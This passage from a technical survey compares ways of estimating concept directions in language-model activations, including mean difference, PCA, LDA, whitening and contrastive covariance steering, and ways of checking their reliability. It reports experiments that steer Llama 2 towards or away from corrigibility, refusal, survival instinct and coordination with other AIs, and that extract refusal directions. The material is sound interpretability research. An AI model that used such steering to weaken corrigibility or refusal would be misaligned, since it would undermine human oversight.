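Im and Li tested their argument on Llama 2-7B-Chat with seven behaviours, including corrigibility (accepting correction by humans) and refusal. They added each vector at layer 13 and measured the percentage of questions on which the model chose the answer that showed the behaviour. They then measured it again with the vector subtracted, which should lower the percentage. For each method, they chose a multiplier between 0.5 and 3 using separate validation questions. Each table cell gives the percentage after adding the vector, followed by the percentage after subtracting it.

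| Behaviour | Mean difference | PCA of pair differences | PCA of pooled activations | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 74 / 10 | 48 / 18 | 48 / 34 | 52 / 14 |
| Corrigibility | 90 / 16 | 68 / 48 | 62 / 62 | 82 / 34 |
| One-boxing (a choice in a decision puzzle) | 64 / 24 | 48 / 40 | 50 / 40 | 50 / 28 |
| Refusal | 90 / 20 | 64 / 64 | 66 / 64 | 80 / 48 |
| Self-awareness | 80 / 12 | 32 / 36 | 32 / 36 | 36 / 16 |
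| Survival instinct | 64 / 18 | 58 / 30 | 58 / 28 | 44 / 26 |
| Wealth seeking | 62 / 28 | 56 / 48 | 56 / 48 | 54 / 30 |

The mean difference did best on every behaviour in both tests. For corrigibility it reached 90%, compared with 68% for PCA of pair differences, and for refusal it reached 90%, compared with 64%. The PCA refusal vector gave the same 64% whether Im and Li added or subtracted it, so it seems to have had almost no consistent effect. PCA did better on coordination and survival instinct than on refusal, and reversing the vector for those two behaviours changed the result by about 30 percentage points.

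Vector length could explain part of the gap. Im and Li kept the mean difference at its natural length but scaled the PCA vectors to length 1, so even the largest multiplier moved an activation by only 3 units. Their classifier vector for corrigibility also suggests that length matters, since it pointed in a similar direction to the mean difference but was much shorter, and it scored 82%.

Besides being short, the PCA vectors for corrigibility pointed the wrong way, which rescaling can't correct. When Im and Li projected the activations onto the mean difference, the positive and negative examples separated clearly. They did not separate along the PCA vectors, and for PCA of pair differences, the two classes differed along a direction nearly at right angles to the vector.

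When PCA of pair differences returns the wrong direction, centring is the most likely cause. Im and Li write that the first component is undefined when all the pair differences are identical, which is true only of centred PCA. For behaviours that steer easily, nuisance variance without centring is a less likely explanation. Braun's measurements at the same layer of the same model imply a single-pair cosine of about 0.5 for these behaviours, so a nuisance direction would need to account for about a quarter of the squared length of the pair differences to become the first component of uncentred PCA. After centring, it could become the first component with a far smaller share.

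Centring cannot explain the poor results for pooled activations, because it preserves the gap between the classes. This suggests that nuisance variance is the cause, and the answer letter is again a plausible source. If the target answer was (A) about as often as (B), pushing the model towards one letter would help on some questions and hurt on others, so the average would change little whether the vector was added or subtracted, as happened for refusal. This would also help explain why, when Im and Li added the vectors, the two PCA methods gave average probabilities for the target answer within half a point of each other on all seven behaviours. Vectors too short to have much effect would also give similar results. Running PCA of pair differences with balanced signs on the same data, and matching the vector lengths, would separate these explanations.

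Im and Li also had GPT-4 rate free-form answers from 1 to 10, and compared the ratings after adding and subtracting each vector. PCA of pair differences changed the rating by between −0.46 and 0.14 points, and the mean difference changed it by between 0.22 and 2.66. The classifier did better than the mean difference on three of the seven behaviours, including corrigibility, where it changed the rating by 7.58 points and the mean difference changed it by 2.28. The vector with the smallest squared error therefore does not always steer best.

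### Where concept directions lie

*Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) found signs that 17 language models place concepts away from their highest-variance directions. Nuisance capture would be rare if concepts lay in those directions. The study computed mean differences for 27 word-level concepts, such as verb endings and translations between languages, from last-layer activations. It then used the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token and turns a last-layer activation into a score for every possible next token, to rank directions by how much the rows vary along them.

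The concept directions lay mostly along the lower-variance principal components. Counting down from the highest-variance component, the components needed to cover half of a concept direction's squared length held 93% of the total variance on average, compared with 76% for random directions. The figure for random directions is above 50% because they spread evenly over all the dimensions, while most of the variance is in relatively few.

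A separate measure, based on the whole curve rather than its halfway point, placed both concept directions and random directions towards the low-variance end in all 17 models. Concept directions were closer to that end than matched random directions in only 13 of the 17. The exceptions were two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE. Subtracting activations might cancel high-variance components, so Acharya and colleagues repeated the analysis on some of the models with linear probes and with features from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many rarely active parts. Neither method involves subtraction, and both gave similar results.

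Acharya and colleagues conclude that PCA-based analyses can miss concepts. Their measurements support this only indirectly, because they ranked directions by variance across the rows of the unembedding matrix, while PCA of pair differences ranks them by variance across those differences. A direction with high variance across the vocabulary can have low variance across the pair differences. Abstract concepts such as honesty may also behave differently from word-level ones.

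In *Invariant Features in Language Models*, Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) measured variance in the activations themselves. They built 1,400 groups of sentences, each with one original question or instruction, 20 paraphrases and 20 versions with a different meaning. In one group, the original question is about the official language of France, and a changed version is about its currency. Their method finds directions along which changes of meaning cause much more variance than paraphrasing does. For comparison, they ran PCA on all the sentences in a group together and kept the same number of directions.

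They then measured the shift between the average activations of two groups with different topics, and calculated how much of its squared length lay outside each set of directions. Across five model families and all layers after the input layer, PCA missed between 26% and 73% of the squared length, while their method missed at most 1.4%. In a further comparison on a Llama model with the expanded dataset, PCA missed 56% at layer 4 and 97% at layer 16, while their method missed less than 1%.

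PCA did capture much more of the shift than chance in most of these tests. Dasgupta and colleagues used 32 directions in their main analyses, and 32 random directions in 4,096 dimensions would miss more than 99% of the shift. The tests involve shifts between topics rather than a single concept, and their PCA baseline is closest to the pooled variant, which is the most affected by variation that pairing would cancel. On the Llama data, contrastive PCA, which subtracts a multiple of the paraphrase covariance before ranking the directions, missed only 1.5% to 7% of the shift. Most of PCA's loss there seems to have come from ranking directions by total variance, whatever its source. *PCA++* (Wu, Sun and Yang, 2025) also identifies structured background noise as a limit on standard PCA, and uses paired observations to correct for it.

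## Using the noise covariance to improve the estimate

When the noise is larger in some directions than in others, the mean difference still converges to the concept shift μ, but μ may not be the best direction for telling the classes apart. Using the noise covariance can improve a probe, but the resulting direction is usually a worse steering vector.

### The concept shift and the classifying direction

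A probe scores single texts, so the noise it faces is the variation within a class. Let Σ_w be the covariance matrix of that variation, assumed equal in both classes. Along a direction u, the class means are u·μ apart and the variance is uᵀΣ_w u. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) looks for the u that maximises

(u·μ)² / (uᵀΣ_w u)

and the solution is the classifying direction

θ = Σ_w⁻¹μ

When the two texts in each pair are unrelated, the covariance Σ of the pair differences is twice the within-class covariance Σ_w, so Σ⁻¹μ points in the same direction as Σ_w⁻¹μ. When the pairs are closely matched, subtraction cancels variation that is still present when the probe scores one text at a time, so Σ_w should be estimated from the individual activations.

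A two-dimensional example shows how far apart the two directions can be. Suppose the concept shifts activations by one unit along the first coordinate, so μ = (1, 0). Each coordinate has noise of variance 0.05, and a nuisance feature, such as formality, adds noise of variance 1 along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2. Each coordinate then has variance 0.55, and their covariance is 0.5.

The classifying direction θ is (1, −0.91), 42 degrees from μ. With Gaussian noise and a threshold halfway between the class means, a probe along μ is right 75% of the time and a probe along θ is right 95% of the time. The second coordinate contains no information about the concept, but it shows how much of the first coordinate is due to formality, and the probe along θ subtracts most of that part.

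The tilt hurts steering. The vector (1, −0.91) equals 1.91 times the concept shift minus 1.29 units of formality, so adding it lowers formality by about two thirds of a standard deviation for every unit of the concept. Adding μ changes only the concept.

The two directions coincide when μ is an eigenvector of Σ_w, which is always true of even noise. A nuisance direction at right angles to μ doesn't separate them either. If the noise is even except along one direction g of length 1, where the variance is 1 + k times as large, then θ is proportional to

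μ − [k/(1 + k)] (g·μ) g

The classifying direction is therefore the concept shift minus most of its overlap with strong nuisance directions. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) relies on a regime where the classifying direction and the concept shift are strongly correlated, and uses one to study the other.

### Steering and detection

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared the two kinds of direction in image models. They use "filter" for a classifier's weight vector and "pattern" for the direction that best predicts the activations from the label. For yes-or-no labels, the pattern equals the mean difference. For an example like the one above, they also proved that logistic regression and support vector machines (classifiers that maximise the gap between classes) favour the tilted direction.

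In their controlled experiments, they planted concepts in images, such as a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma pictures in a skin cancer dataset. They then ran a network on the same picture with and without the timestamp and recorded the true change in activation. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, on three datasets, the mean difference aligned with that change better than the classifier did, while the classifier separated the classes better. Theory predicts this ranking, because the true change is the concept shift by definition. The experiments add evidence that the tilt is substantial in real networks.

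Pahde and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks to ignore the planted concept, using each vector to specify that concept. On images that all had the timestamp, VGG16's accuracy was 28% before the correction, at most 37% after correction with a classifier's vector, and 69% after correction with the mean difference. The mean difference had a much smaller advantage in other networks (71% against 69% in ResNet50, and 73% against 72% in a vision transformer).

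The mean difference was also more robust to having few examples or mislabelled ones. Random labelling errors shorten it but don't change its direction, because they only mix the two class means. However, Pahde and colleagues suggest that classifiers may be better for deciding whether a concept is present in an input.

A mean difference can therefore separate the classes poorly and still be a good estimate of μ. Braun illustrates a case where positive and negative activations overlap heavily along the mean difference, but a linear classifier separates them fairly well, so he checks separability with LDA and logistic regression.

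### Whitening

Whitening multiplies each activation by Σ_w^(−1/2), which gives the noise a variance of 1 in every direction. Using the mean difference of the whitened activations as a probe on them is equivalent to using Σ_w⁻¹μ̂ as a probe on the original activations. Σ_w⁻¹μ̂ is the LDA direction, so LDA is a mean-difference probe applied after whitening.

The earlier sample-size rule also carries over. If Σ is known, the alignment after whitening is

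A² ≈ n / (n + t′), with t′ = d / (μᵀΣ⁻¹μ)

For unrelated pairs, this A is the probe's separation as a fraction of the best possible separation. If μ lies along directions with a quarter of the average noise variance, t′ is a quarter of the t for the unwhitened mean difference, and the probe needs a quarter as many pairs to reach a given A. If those directions have four times the average variance, it needs four times as many.

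Whitening also removes arbitrary differences in scale. If we multiply one coordinate of every activation by 1,000, that coordinate of the mean difference grows by the same factor, while its weight in an unregularised logistic regression shrinks by that factor. Both changes are correct, because a steering vector has to match the new scale and a probe has to cancel it.

### Regularised logistic regression

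Logistic regression chooses θ to minimise a penalty for wrong or uncertain predictions. Researchers usually add η‖θ‖², which discourages large weights. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, rewrote this term in whitened coordinates. If vⱼ is the weight on the j-th whitened coordinate and λⱼ is the variance along that direction before whitening, the term becomes

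η (v₁²/λ₁ + v₂²/λ₂ + …)

Relying on a low-variance direction therefore costs more, even if it separates the classes equally well.

With a very strong penalty, logistic regression returns the direction of the mean difference, because that is the direction in which the loss falls fastest from θ = 0. With almost no penalty, plenty of data and Gaussian classes, it returns Σ_w⁻¹μ. Adding a constant η to every eigenvalue of Σ_w in LDA moves between the same two directions. In the two-dimensional example, with unlimited data:

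| Constant added, η | Alignment with the concept shift | Accuracy as a probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 92% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 83% |
| Very large | 1 | 75% |

A penalty tuned for accuracy on held-out texts will not generally be the best one for steering.

Holstege and colleagues also show that whitening can reduce the influence of some confounds. In their simulation, a core feature averages +1 in positive examples and −1 in negative ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A spurious feature is five times as large but matches the label in only 90% of the training examples. The mean difference is 2 along the core feature and 8 along the spurious one, so the mean-difference direction has a cosine of 0.24 with the core direction. But within a class, the core feature has a variance of 0.01 and the spurious feature 9.25. Dividing the mean differences by these variances gives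 a weight of 200 to the core feature and 0.9 to the spurious one.

With 1,000 training examples, whitened logistic regression was almost perfect on test data where the spurious feature was uninformative, as long as there were fewer noise features than examples. With more noise features, it got worse but still did much better than ordinary logistic regression. The correction depends on examples in which the spurious feature disagrees with the label. A confound that is equally strong in every positive example has little variance within the class, so whitening would give it more weight.

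### Fewer examples than dimensions

Using the noise covariance this way requires a good estimate of Σ_w, which a small contrast dataset can't provide. With 100 pairs, the activations of the 200 texts vary in at most 198 independent directions after subtracting each class's mean. The activation space has 4,096 dimensions, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 3,898 of them and the estimated matrix has no inverse.

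Software often uses the pseudoinverse, which inverts the matrix within those 198 directions and ignores the rest. With even noise, the 198 directions contain only about 5% (198/4,096) of the squared length of μ, so no combination of them can have an alignment above about 0.22. In the weak case, LDA would misclassify at least 25% of new texts, while the mean difference from the same 200 texts would misclassify about 5%.

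Peter Bickel and Elizaveta Levina proved the general result in 2004. As *Supervised Classification Using Sparse Fisher's LDA* (2013) summarises it, the error rate of LDA with the sample covariance tends to 1/2, no better than guessing, as the ratio of examples to dimensions tends to 0. *Fast rate of convergence in high dimensional linear discriminant analysis* (2009) strengthens this by showing that LDA falls short of the best possible error rate whenever that ratio stays below some constant less than 1.

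Having slightly more examples than dimensions isn't enough either. *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis* (2017) finds that estimating the covariance from N examples in d dimensions multiplies the separation between the classes by √(1 − d/N), on top of the loss from estimating the means. With 5,000 texts in 4,096 dimensions, this factor is 0.43. Raising it to about 0.9 takes five times as many texts as dimensions, or roughly 20,000.

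Bickel and Levina also showed that the independence rule, which uses each coordinate's variance but ignores all correlations, does better than LDA when examples are scarce. But ignoring correlations can also reduce accuracy. In the two-dimensional example, both coordinates have the same variance, so the independence rule returns μ, which is 75% accurate. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (2010) gives an example with a known covariance in which the independence rule has an error rate of 30.9%, compared with 6.7% for LDA.

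The 2004 proof depends on the pseudoinverse and does not cover regularised estimates of the covariance. The proof is a reason not to invert the raw sample covariance matrix, but a better estimate of the covariance can still be useful.

### Better estimates of the covariance

One remedy is shrinkage, which pulls the estimated eigenvalues towards less extreme values. Even with 8,192 samples of noise in 4,096 dimensions, the sample eigenvalues range from about 0.09 to 2.9 when the true ones are all 1. Inverting them would give some directions 34 times the weight of others, when all should have equal weight. Holstege and colleagues use a method by Ledoit and Wolf that keeps the sample eigenvectors and adjusts each eigenvalue separately, to minimise the expected squared error of the whole covariance matrix when n and d are both large.

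A cruder approach is to drop the low-variance directions. *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (2026) whitens 768-dimensional vectors by keeping the top 256 principal components, which hold 99.7% of the variance, and adding a small constant to each eigenvalue. Dropping the other components is risky for concept directions, because indirect evidence from Acharya and colleagues suggests that these directions may lie mostly along low-variance components.

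The other remedy is more data, which doesn't need labels. If a fraction π of a large collection of activations is positive, its overall covariance is

Σ_w + π(1 − π)μμᵀ

The extra term changes the length of the classifying direction but not where it points. A researcher can therefore estimate μ from 50 contrast pairs and the covariance from 100,000 unlabelled activations, which take only computing time to collect. If the noise were equal in every direction, the eigenvalues of the estimated covariance would stay between about 0.64 and 1.45.

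The unlabelled texts should resemble the texts the probe will be used on. If formality and the concept overlap differently in the two sets, the probe will subtract the wrong amount of formality. More unlabelled texts also don't reduce the noise in μ̂, so the number of contrast pairs still limits A.

### Subtracting background variation without labels

PCA has the opposite weakness to LDA, in that it favours nuisance directions with large variance. Several methods keep the eigenvector calculation but change what it maximises.

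Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, start from the pairs that contrast-consistent search uses. If x and y are again the projections of a pair's two centred activations onto u, PCA of the pair differences maximises the average of x² + y² − 2xy. Their difference version subtracts the average of x² + y², leaving

average of −2xy

A nuisance that varies independently in the two members averages to zero here, and one that both members share, such as the topic, lowers u's score. Anything that reliably takes opposite values in the two members, such as a swapped answer letter, still scores well. Their ratio version divides by the average of x² + y² instead of subtracting it.

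They tested both versions on Llama-2-7B. On activations at the final full stop, PCA was near chance for three datasets on which the difference version did well:

| Dataset | PCA of pair differences | Difference version | Best of PCA's first five components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 56% | 93% | 94% (fourth) |
| Cities and countries | 51% | 99% | 97% (second) |
| Amazon reviews | 53% | 93% | 92% (second) |

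The last column shows that PCA found the concept in these cases but ranked it below something with more variance. The methods performed similarly on most of the other datasets.

The eigenvalues also help to check whether the pairs isolate one feature. If they do, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest. On COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, two were much larger. The first direction encoded whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, and it predicted truth no better than chance. The second predicted truth with 70% accuracy.

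Schouten and Bloem hoped to find separate directions for classification and intervention but report that they did not succeed. In the simple model where the two members of a pair have independent noise, the difference version would recover μ and the ratio version would recover Σ_w⁻¹μ. But well-matched pairs share much of their noise, which tilts the difference version away from μ too.

PCA+ and PCA++, from Wu and colleagues, need two observations with the same signal and separate backgrounds. Contrast pairs could supply these if each question came in two wordings, giving pair differences δᵢ and δᵢ′ with the same unknown sign. PCA+ finds the top eigenvector of

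S⁺ = average of (δᵢδᵢ′ᵀ + δᵢ′δᵢᵀ)/2

With unlimited data, noise that is independent between the wordings cancels, leaving μμᵀ. In a finite sample, strong background variation still correlates between the wordings by chance. Wu and colleagues proved an upper bound on how well PCA+ aligns with the signal when there is one signal direction of variance λ_A, one background direction of variance λ_B, and noise of variance 1 in every direction. When the number of pairs n and the number of dimensions d are both large, the squared alignment is at most 2λ_A/√(λ_B·d/n). With λ_A = 10, λ_B = 1,000 and 100 pairs in 4,096 dimensions, the alignment is at most about 0.31.

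PCA++ maximises uᵀS⁺u subject to uᵀSu = 1, where S is the ordinary uncentred covariance. This maximises the share of the variance along u that the two observations have in common, so a large unshared background no longer raises the objective. The population solution is S⁻¹μ, which points in the same direction as Σ⁻¹μ. PCA++ therefore estimates a direction for classification, while PCA+ estimates the concept shift. The two directions coincide when signal and background are orthogonal, as Wu and colleagues assume.

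S has no inverse when n is below d, so they use an approximation built from its top few eigenvectors. Including too many eigenvectors brings the noise back, and too few could leave out the concept. They tested the method on simulations, corrupted digit images and single-cell gene activity, so how well it works on language models is an open question.

### Contrastive covariance steering

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, use labelled examples of several other concepts to decide which parts of a mean difference to remove. Their method has three steps:

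1. Average the class means to get a grand mean, and take the target class's displacement from it, δ_t.
2. For each class, compute the scatter matrix S_c, the average of hhᵀ over its activations h measured from the grand mean. Find the top k eigenvectors of S_t − r × (average S_c of the other classes).
3. Project δ_t onto those k directions and use the result as the steering vector.

The eigenvectors are the directions along which the target class is spread out or displaced but the other classes are not. The weight r sets how much a direction is penalized for spread in the other classes.

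To test whether this removes confounds, Xenos and colleagues deliberately confounded the training data with topic. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, sorted the examples into five topic groups, and drew about 90% of the training examples from one group. A language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria (the concept, relevance and fluency), and they combined the ratings into one score.

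| Steering vector | Training data | Score | Cosine with the topic direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement from the grand mean, unprojected | Balanced | 0.565 | |
| Displacement from the grand mean, unprojected | Skewed | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| Contrastive covariance steering | Skewed | 0.543 | 0.071 |
| Displacement with the topic direction removed by hand | Skewed | 0.583 | |

A direction that has a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction can have a cosine of at most 0.53 with any direction orthogonal to the topic. The projection removed nearly all of the topic without using topic labels, and it kept 88% of the method's own score on balanced data. This worked because the other classes also varied by topic. If a confound appeared only in the target class, the method would treat it as part of the concept.

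In the main comparison, contrastive covariance steering beat every other steering method on all four benchmarks in all three models. One of the baselines follows *Representation Engineering* but is uncentred. It subtracts the average negative activation from every positive one and takes the top component without removing the mean. The scores for Gemma-2-9B were:

| Benchmark | Mean difference | Uncentred representation engineering | Contrastive covariance steering |
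|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (truthful and informative answers) | 84.8 | 79.9 | 92.2 |
| AxBench | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Personality traits | 77.2 | 75.8 | 82.4 |
| Emotions | 78.9 | 78.4 | 89.4 |

The mean difference scored higher than the uncentred baseline on all four, mostly by a little. The gap on personality traits was larger in the other models, at 77.2 to 71.8 in Qwen3-8B and 75.2 to 68.8 in Llama-3.1-8B. In two examples from Xenos and colleagues, the two vectors promoted the same three words most strongly, which suggests they pointed in similar directions. This fits the earlier account of PCA, in which centring causes most of the damage.

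Some of the advantage of contrastive covariance steering comes from tuning. Xenos and colleagues chose k and r separately for each concept, while the mean difference has only a steering strength to adjust. With k = 32 and r = 1 for every concept, the method still won 10 of the 12 comparisons, but its AxBench score in Gemma fell from 0.84 to 0.70. Five to ten other concepts were enough for most of the benefit. Xenos and colleagues warn that the scatter matrices become unreliable when each concept has very few examples, which is when a better estimator would be most useful.

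### Shrinking towards a prior direction

With only a handful of pairs, a rough guess at the direction can help more than a covariance matrix. Charles Stein and Willard James showed that moving several noisy averages towards a common target reduces their total squared error. *James-Stein for the Leading Eigenvector* (Goldberg and Kercheval, 2022) describes a version for the first principal component.

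Let h be that component, L its eigenvalue, ℓ the average of the other nonzero eigenvalues, and p the projection of h onto a prior direction q. The improved estimate is

h′ = p + w(h − p), with w = 1 − (ℓ/L)/(1 − ‖p‖²)

If L barely exceeds ℓ, h is mostly noise and w is small, so the estimate moves most of the way to the prior. If L is much larger than ℓ, the estimate stays close to h.

In the strong case with ten pairs, uncentred PCA has an alignment of 0.54, L is about 584σ², and ℓ is about 409σ². A prior with an alignment of 0.7 gives w = 0.18, and the combined estimate has an alignment of 0.76, better than either alone. A prior with an alignment of 0.3 would raise the alignment only from 0.54 to 0.58. With 100 pairs, the data alone reach 0.90, and the 0.7 prior adds about 0.01.

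The prior could be a vector for the same concept from another prompt format or an earlier version of the model. Goldberg and Kercheval mention a similar use in finance, where a component from an earlier period improves the estimate for the current period. They report that adding randomly chosen priors does not worsen the estimate in the high-dimensional limit. A prior with the same confound as the new data is riskier, because the two errors reinforce each other.

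Their theory assumes a single spike and a fixed number of samples as the dimension grows. Their standard prior is a vector with all entries equal. This makes sense for stock data because share prices mostly rise and fall together, but there is no obvious reason why a concept should shift every coordinate of an activation the same way.

### Choosing an estimator

| Purpose | Available data | Estimator |
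|---|---|---|
| Steering | Well-matched labelled pairs, any number | Mean difference |
| Steering | Possible confounds, plus ample examples of five or more other concepts | Contrastive covariance steering |
| Detection | Few labelled pairs and no background data | Mean difference |
| Detection | Few labelled pairs and unlabelled activations numbering many times d | Mean difference multiplied by the inverse of a shrunken covariance |
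| Detection | Labelled texts numbering at least five times d | LDA or lightly regularised logistic regression |
| Either | Pairs with unknown signs | Uncentred PCA, or the difference version of the contrastive eigenproblem if nuisance variance is large |
| Either | About ten pairs and a trusted related direction | Shrinkage towards that direction |

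## Checking a direction estimated from few pairs

A researcher who has estimated a direction from 50 pairs can't compute its alignment with the true direction, which is unknown, but can estimate that alignment from the same pairs. Splitting the sample, flipping signs and comparing eigenvalues all work without new data, but none of them can detect a confound. Detecting one requires new texts.

### Split-half agreement for the mean difference

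Divide the n pairs into two equal halves, compute a mean difference from each, and call the cosine between them h. The two estimates share μ but have independent noise, so their dot product averages ‖μ‖². Each half has n/2 pairs, which gives each estimate an expected squared length of ‖μ‖² + 2tr(Σ)/n. With t = tr(Σ)/‖μ‖² as before,

h ≈ 1 / (1 + 2t/n)

This rearranges to t/n = (1 − h)/(2h). Substituting that into A² ≈ 1/(1 + t/n) gives the alignment of the full sample:

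A² ≈ 2h / (1 + h)

If h is 0.8, A² is 1.6/1.8, or 0.89, and the alignment is 0.94.

| Split-half cosine, h | Alignment of the full-sample estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 |

The alignment is higher than h because h compares two noisy vectors, each estimated from only half the data.

Charles Spearman and William Brown published this correction in 1910 for psychological tests. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) studies its use on brain recordings, where √(2h/(1 + h)) estimates the correlation between an averaged recording and the noise-free response. The correction assumes that every trial contains the same signal plus independent noise. The paper also shows that a related estimator, based on variances, is too low when the signal differs between trials. Setting that estimator's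 negative values to zero biases it upwards when the signal is weak, because it removes results that are low by chance but keeps those that are high by chance. Dropping splits with a negative h would cause the same bias. It is safer to average h over many splits and then apply the correction once.

Contrast pairs violate the independence assumption more often than any other. Suppose 100 pairs are made from five wordings and twenty questions, each pair's difference has a cosine of c = 0.2 with the true direction, and a tenth of the noise comes from wording. A random split puts all five wordings in both halves, so the halves share the wording noise and it is counted as signal. The split-half cosine would be about 0.77, which implies an alignment of 0.93 with the true direction, but the actual alignment is 0.77. Putting all the pairs with a given wording in the same half avoids this error.

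*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* follows this rule for topics. It measures a sentiment direction in four models using 25 topics with four pairs each. Ten topics are used to choose the layer and the other fifteen are used for the split-half test, with seven in one half and eight in the other. Using separate topics matters because the highest h among the layers in a sample is usually slightly inflated by chance. The figures below are for texts by native writers and activations at the last token. The third column shows the paper's figures after the correction.

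| Language | Split-half cosine | Implied alignment, 60 pairs | Probe accuracy at the same layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.74–0.87 | 0.92–0.96 | 96.7–100% |
| Hausa | 0.59–0.76 | 0.86–0.93 | 76.7–86.7% |
| Yoruba | 0.10–0.40 | 0.43–0.76 | 62.5–74.2% |

The lowest Yoruba figure has a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.30, so it may not reflect a reproducible direction. A probe at that layer still classified 62.5% of new messages correctly, so above-chance probe accuracy is no substitute for measuring h. With only 25 topics, the choice of topics also matters. For the same model and language, h ranged from −0.12 to 0.28 depending on how the topics were divided.

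The formula for h fits real activations closely when the signal is strong. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, computed a refusal direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts. At six layers, the split-half cosines predicted from the measured separation between the classes were 0.978 to 0.994, and the observed values were within 0.0008 of the predictions. The prediction uses only the total variance, so this result doesn't test whether the noise is even. The single-pair cosines implied by these figures range from 0.51 to 0.74, far above the strong case. The two sets of prompts came from different datasets, so some of the measured separation may reflect style rather than harmfulness.

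### Comparing two estimated directions

Split-half agreement also provides a baseline for judging the cosine between two vectors. If two independent samples estimate the same direction with alignments A₁ and A₂, the expected cosine between the estimates is A₁A₂. Two vectors with h = 0.8 each would have a cosine of about 0.89 if they differed only by sampling noise.

*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to directions for two kinds of diagnostic error. It compares the cosine between the two directions with each direction's split-half cosine, rather than with 1. An uncorrected split-half cosine is a slightly too low benchmark, because each half has less data than the full directions being compared.

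Varshney used this approach to test whether compressing a model moves its refusal direction. When the weights were stored with 4 bits each, the direction had a cosine of 0.965 with the original. Directions estimated from two halves of the sample within the compressed model had a cosine of 0.980 with each other, with a standard deviation of 0.005 across splits, so Varshney concluded that the direction had rotated. With 8 bits, the cosine with the original was 0.9999, and Varshney found no movement.

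The product A₁A₂ applies only when the errors are independent. Varshney used the same prompts for both models, so the errors partly match, and the cosine should be higher than the product if the direction has not changed. That makes the 4-bit result more convincing. In the sentiment study, directions from texts translated into English and back had a higher cosine with the original direction than the corresponding reference in all fifteen comparisons, probably because both versions of the texts share the same quirks.

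### A sign-flip test for the mean difference

With very few pairs, the mean difference may be only noise. One way to check is to multiply each whole pair difference by +1 or −1 at random, average the results, and record the length of that average, repeating this a thousand times. If the pair differences were only noise, symmetric around zero, the flips would not change their distribution, and the real mean difference would typically be about as long as the flipped means. If there is a real shift, the random signs tend to cancel it, making the flipped means shorter.

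The weak case with 20 pairs shows how sensitive this test is. The real mean difference is about 14.9σ long, while the flipped ones average about 14.3σ with a standard deviation of only 0.16σ, so the real one is more than three standard deviations longer. Yet its alignment is just 0.28. Passing the test means a shift exists, but the vector may still be a poor estimate of it.

The test also needs at least six pairs to reach significance at the 5% level. Reversing all the signs at once leaves the length the same, so five pairs have only 16 distinct sign patterns, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/16. Pairs that share a wording or topic have correlated noise, so their signs should be flipped together. A dataset with five wordings therefore can't reach the 5% level, however many questions it has.

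A confound passes this test as easily as the concept does, because it also shifts the mean.

### Testing PCA against noise

A direction found with uncentred PCA needs a different test, because flipping signs doesn't change the eigenvalues or the first component.

The solver is an easy source of error to rule out first. bamdad's runs of repeng showed that a randomised solver can return noticeably different vectors from identical data. According to the documentation for the Python library scikit-learn, its PCA function uses a randomised solver by default for large inputs when the user requests relatively few components. Setting the solver to "full" removes the problem, whereas fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable but leaves any approximation error in place. An exact solution takes little computation with few pairs because, for 100 pairs, the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has the same nonzero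 eigenvalues as the 100 × 100 matrix of dot products divided by 100. For data that should stay uncentred, the documentation refers users to a separate function, TruncatedSVD.

*Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (Hong, Sheng and Dobriban, 2020) gets a null distribution for the eigenvalues by randomly flipping the signs of individual numbers. The researcher arranges the pair differences in a table with one row per pair and one column per coordinate, then reverses the sign of each entry with probability one half. This scrambles a direction that many rows share but keeps the size of every entry. The researcher compares the original table's largest singular value, √(n × top eigenvalue), with the largest ones from the flipped tables. If it has to exceed the values from all of 19 flipped tables, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20.

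That guarantee holds at any sample size, as long as the noise entries are independent and symmetric around zero. Their variances may differ. In a simulation with 60 samples in 5,000 dimensions, the method found a component in 1% of datasets that contained only noise, while three of the competing methods found one in every such dataset. Shuffling each column, an older way of building a null, works well when the noise is even across samples but fails when some samples are noisier than others. In one such example with a single true component, shuffling selected eleven components.

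Activations don't fit the assumption of independent coordinates well. If a nuisance such as formality varies along one direction spread over hundreds of coordinates, the flips destroy that pattern too, so the test counts the nuisance as signal. Hong and colleagues adapt the method to noise that is dependent within known blocks of entries, but the coordinates of an activation don't come in obvious blocks. For contrast pairs, the test can therefore show that some direction has more variance than independent noise would produce, but not that this direction is the concept.

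When the noise is roughly equal in all directions, a quicker check is to compare the top eigenvalue with the noise edge, (1 + √γ)²σ². Dividing the average squared length of the pair differences by d gives an estimate of σ². With 50 pairs in 4,096 dimensions, the largest noise eigenvalue varies by about 1σ² between samples, so the weak concept's eigenvalue, about 4σ² above the edge, would usually stand out. Uneven noise raises the true edge above the formula's value, which produces false alarms.

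### Estimating PCA's alignment from the eigenvalues

Let L again be the top eigenvalue of the uncentred matrix and ℓ the average of the remaining nonzero ones. An estimate of the first component's alignment is

A² ≈ 1 − ℓ/L

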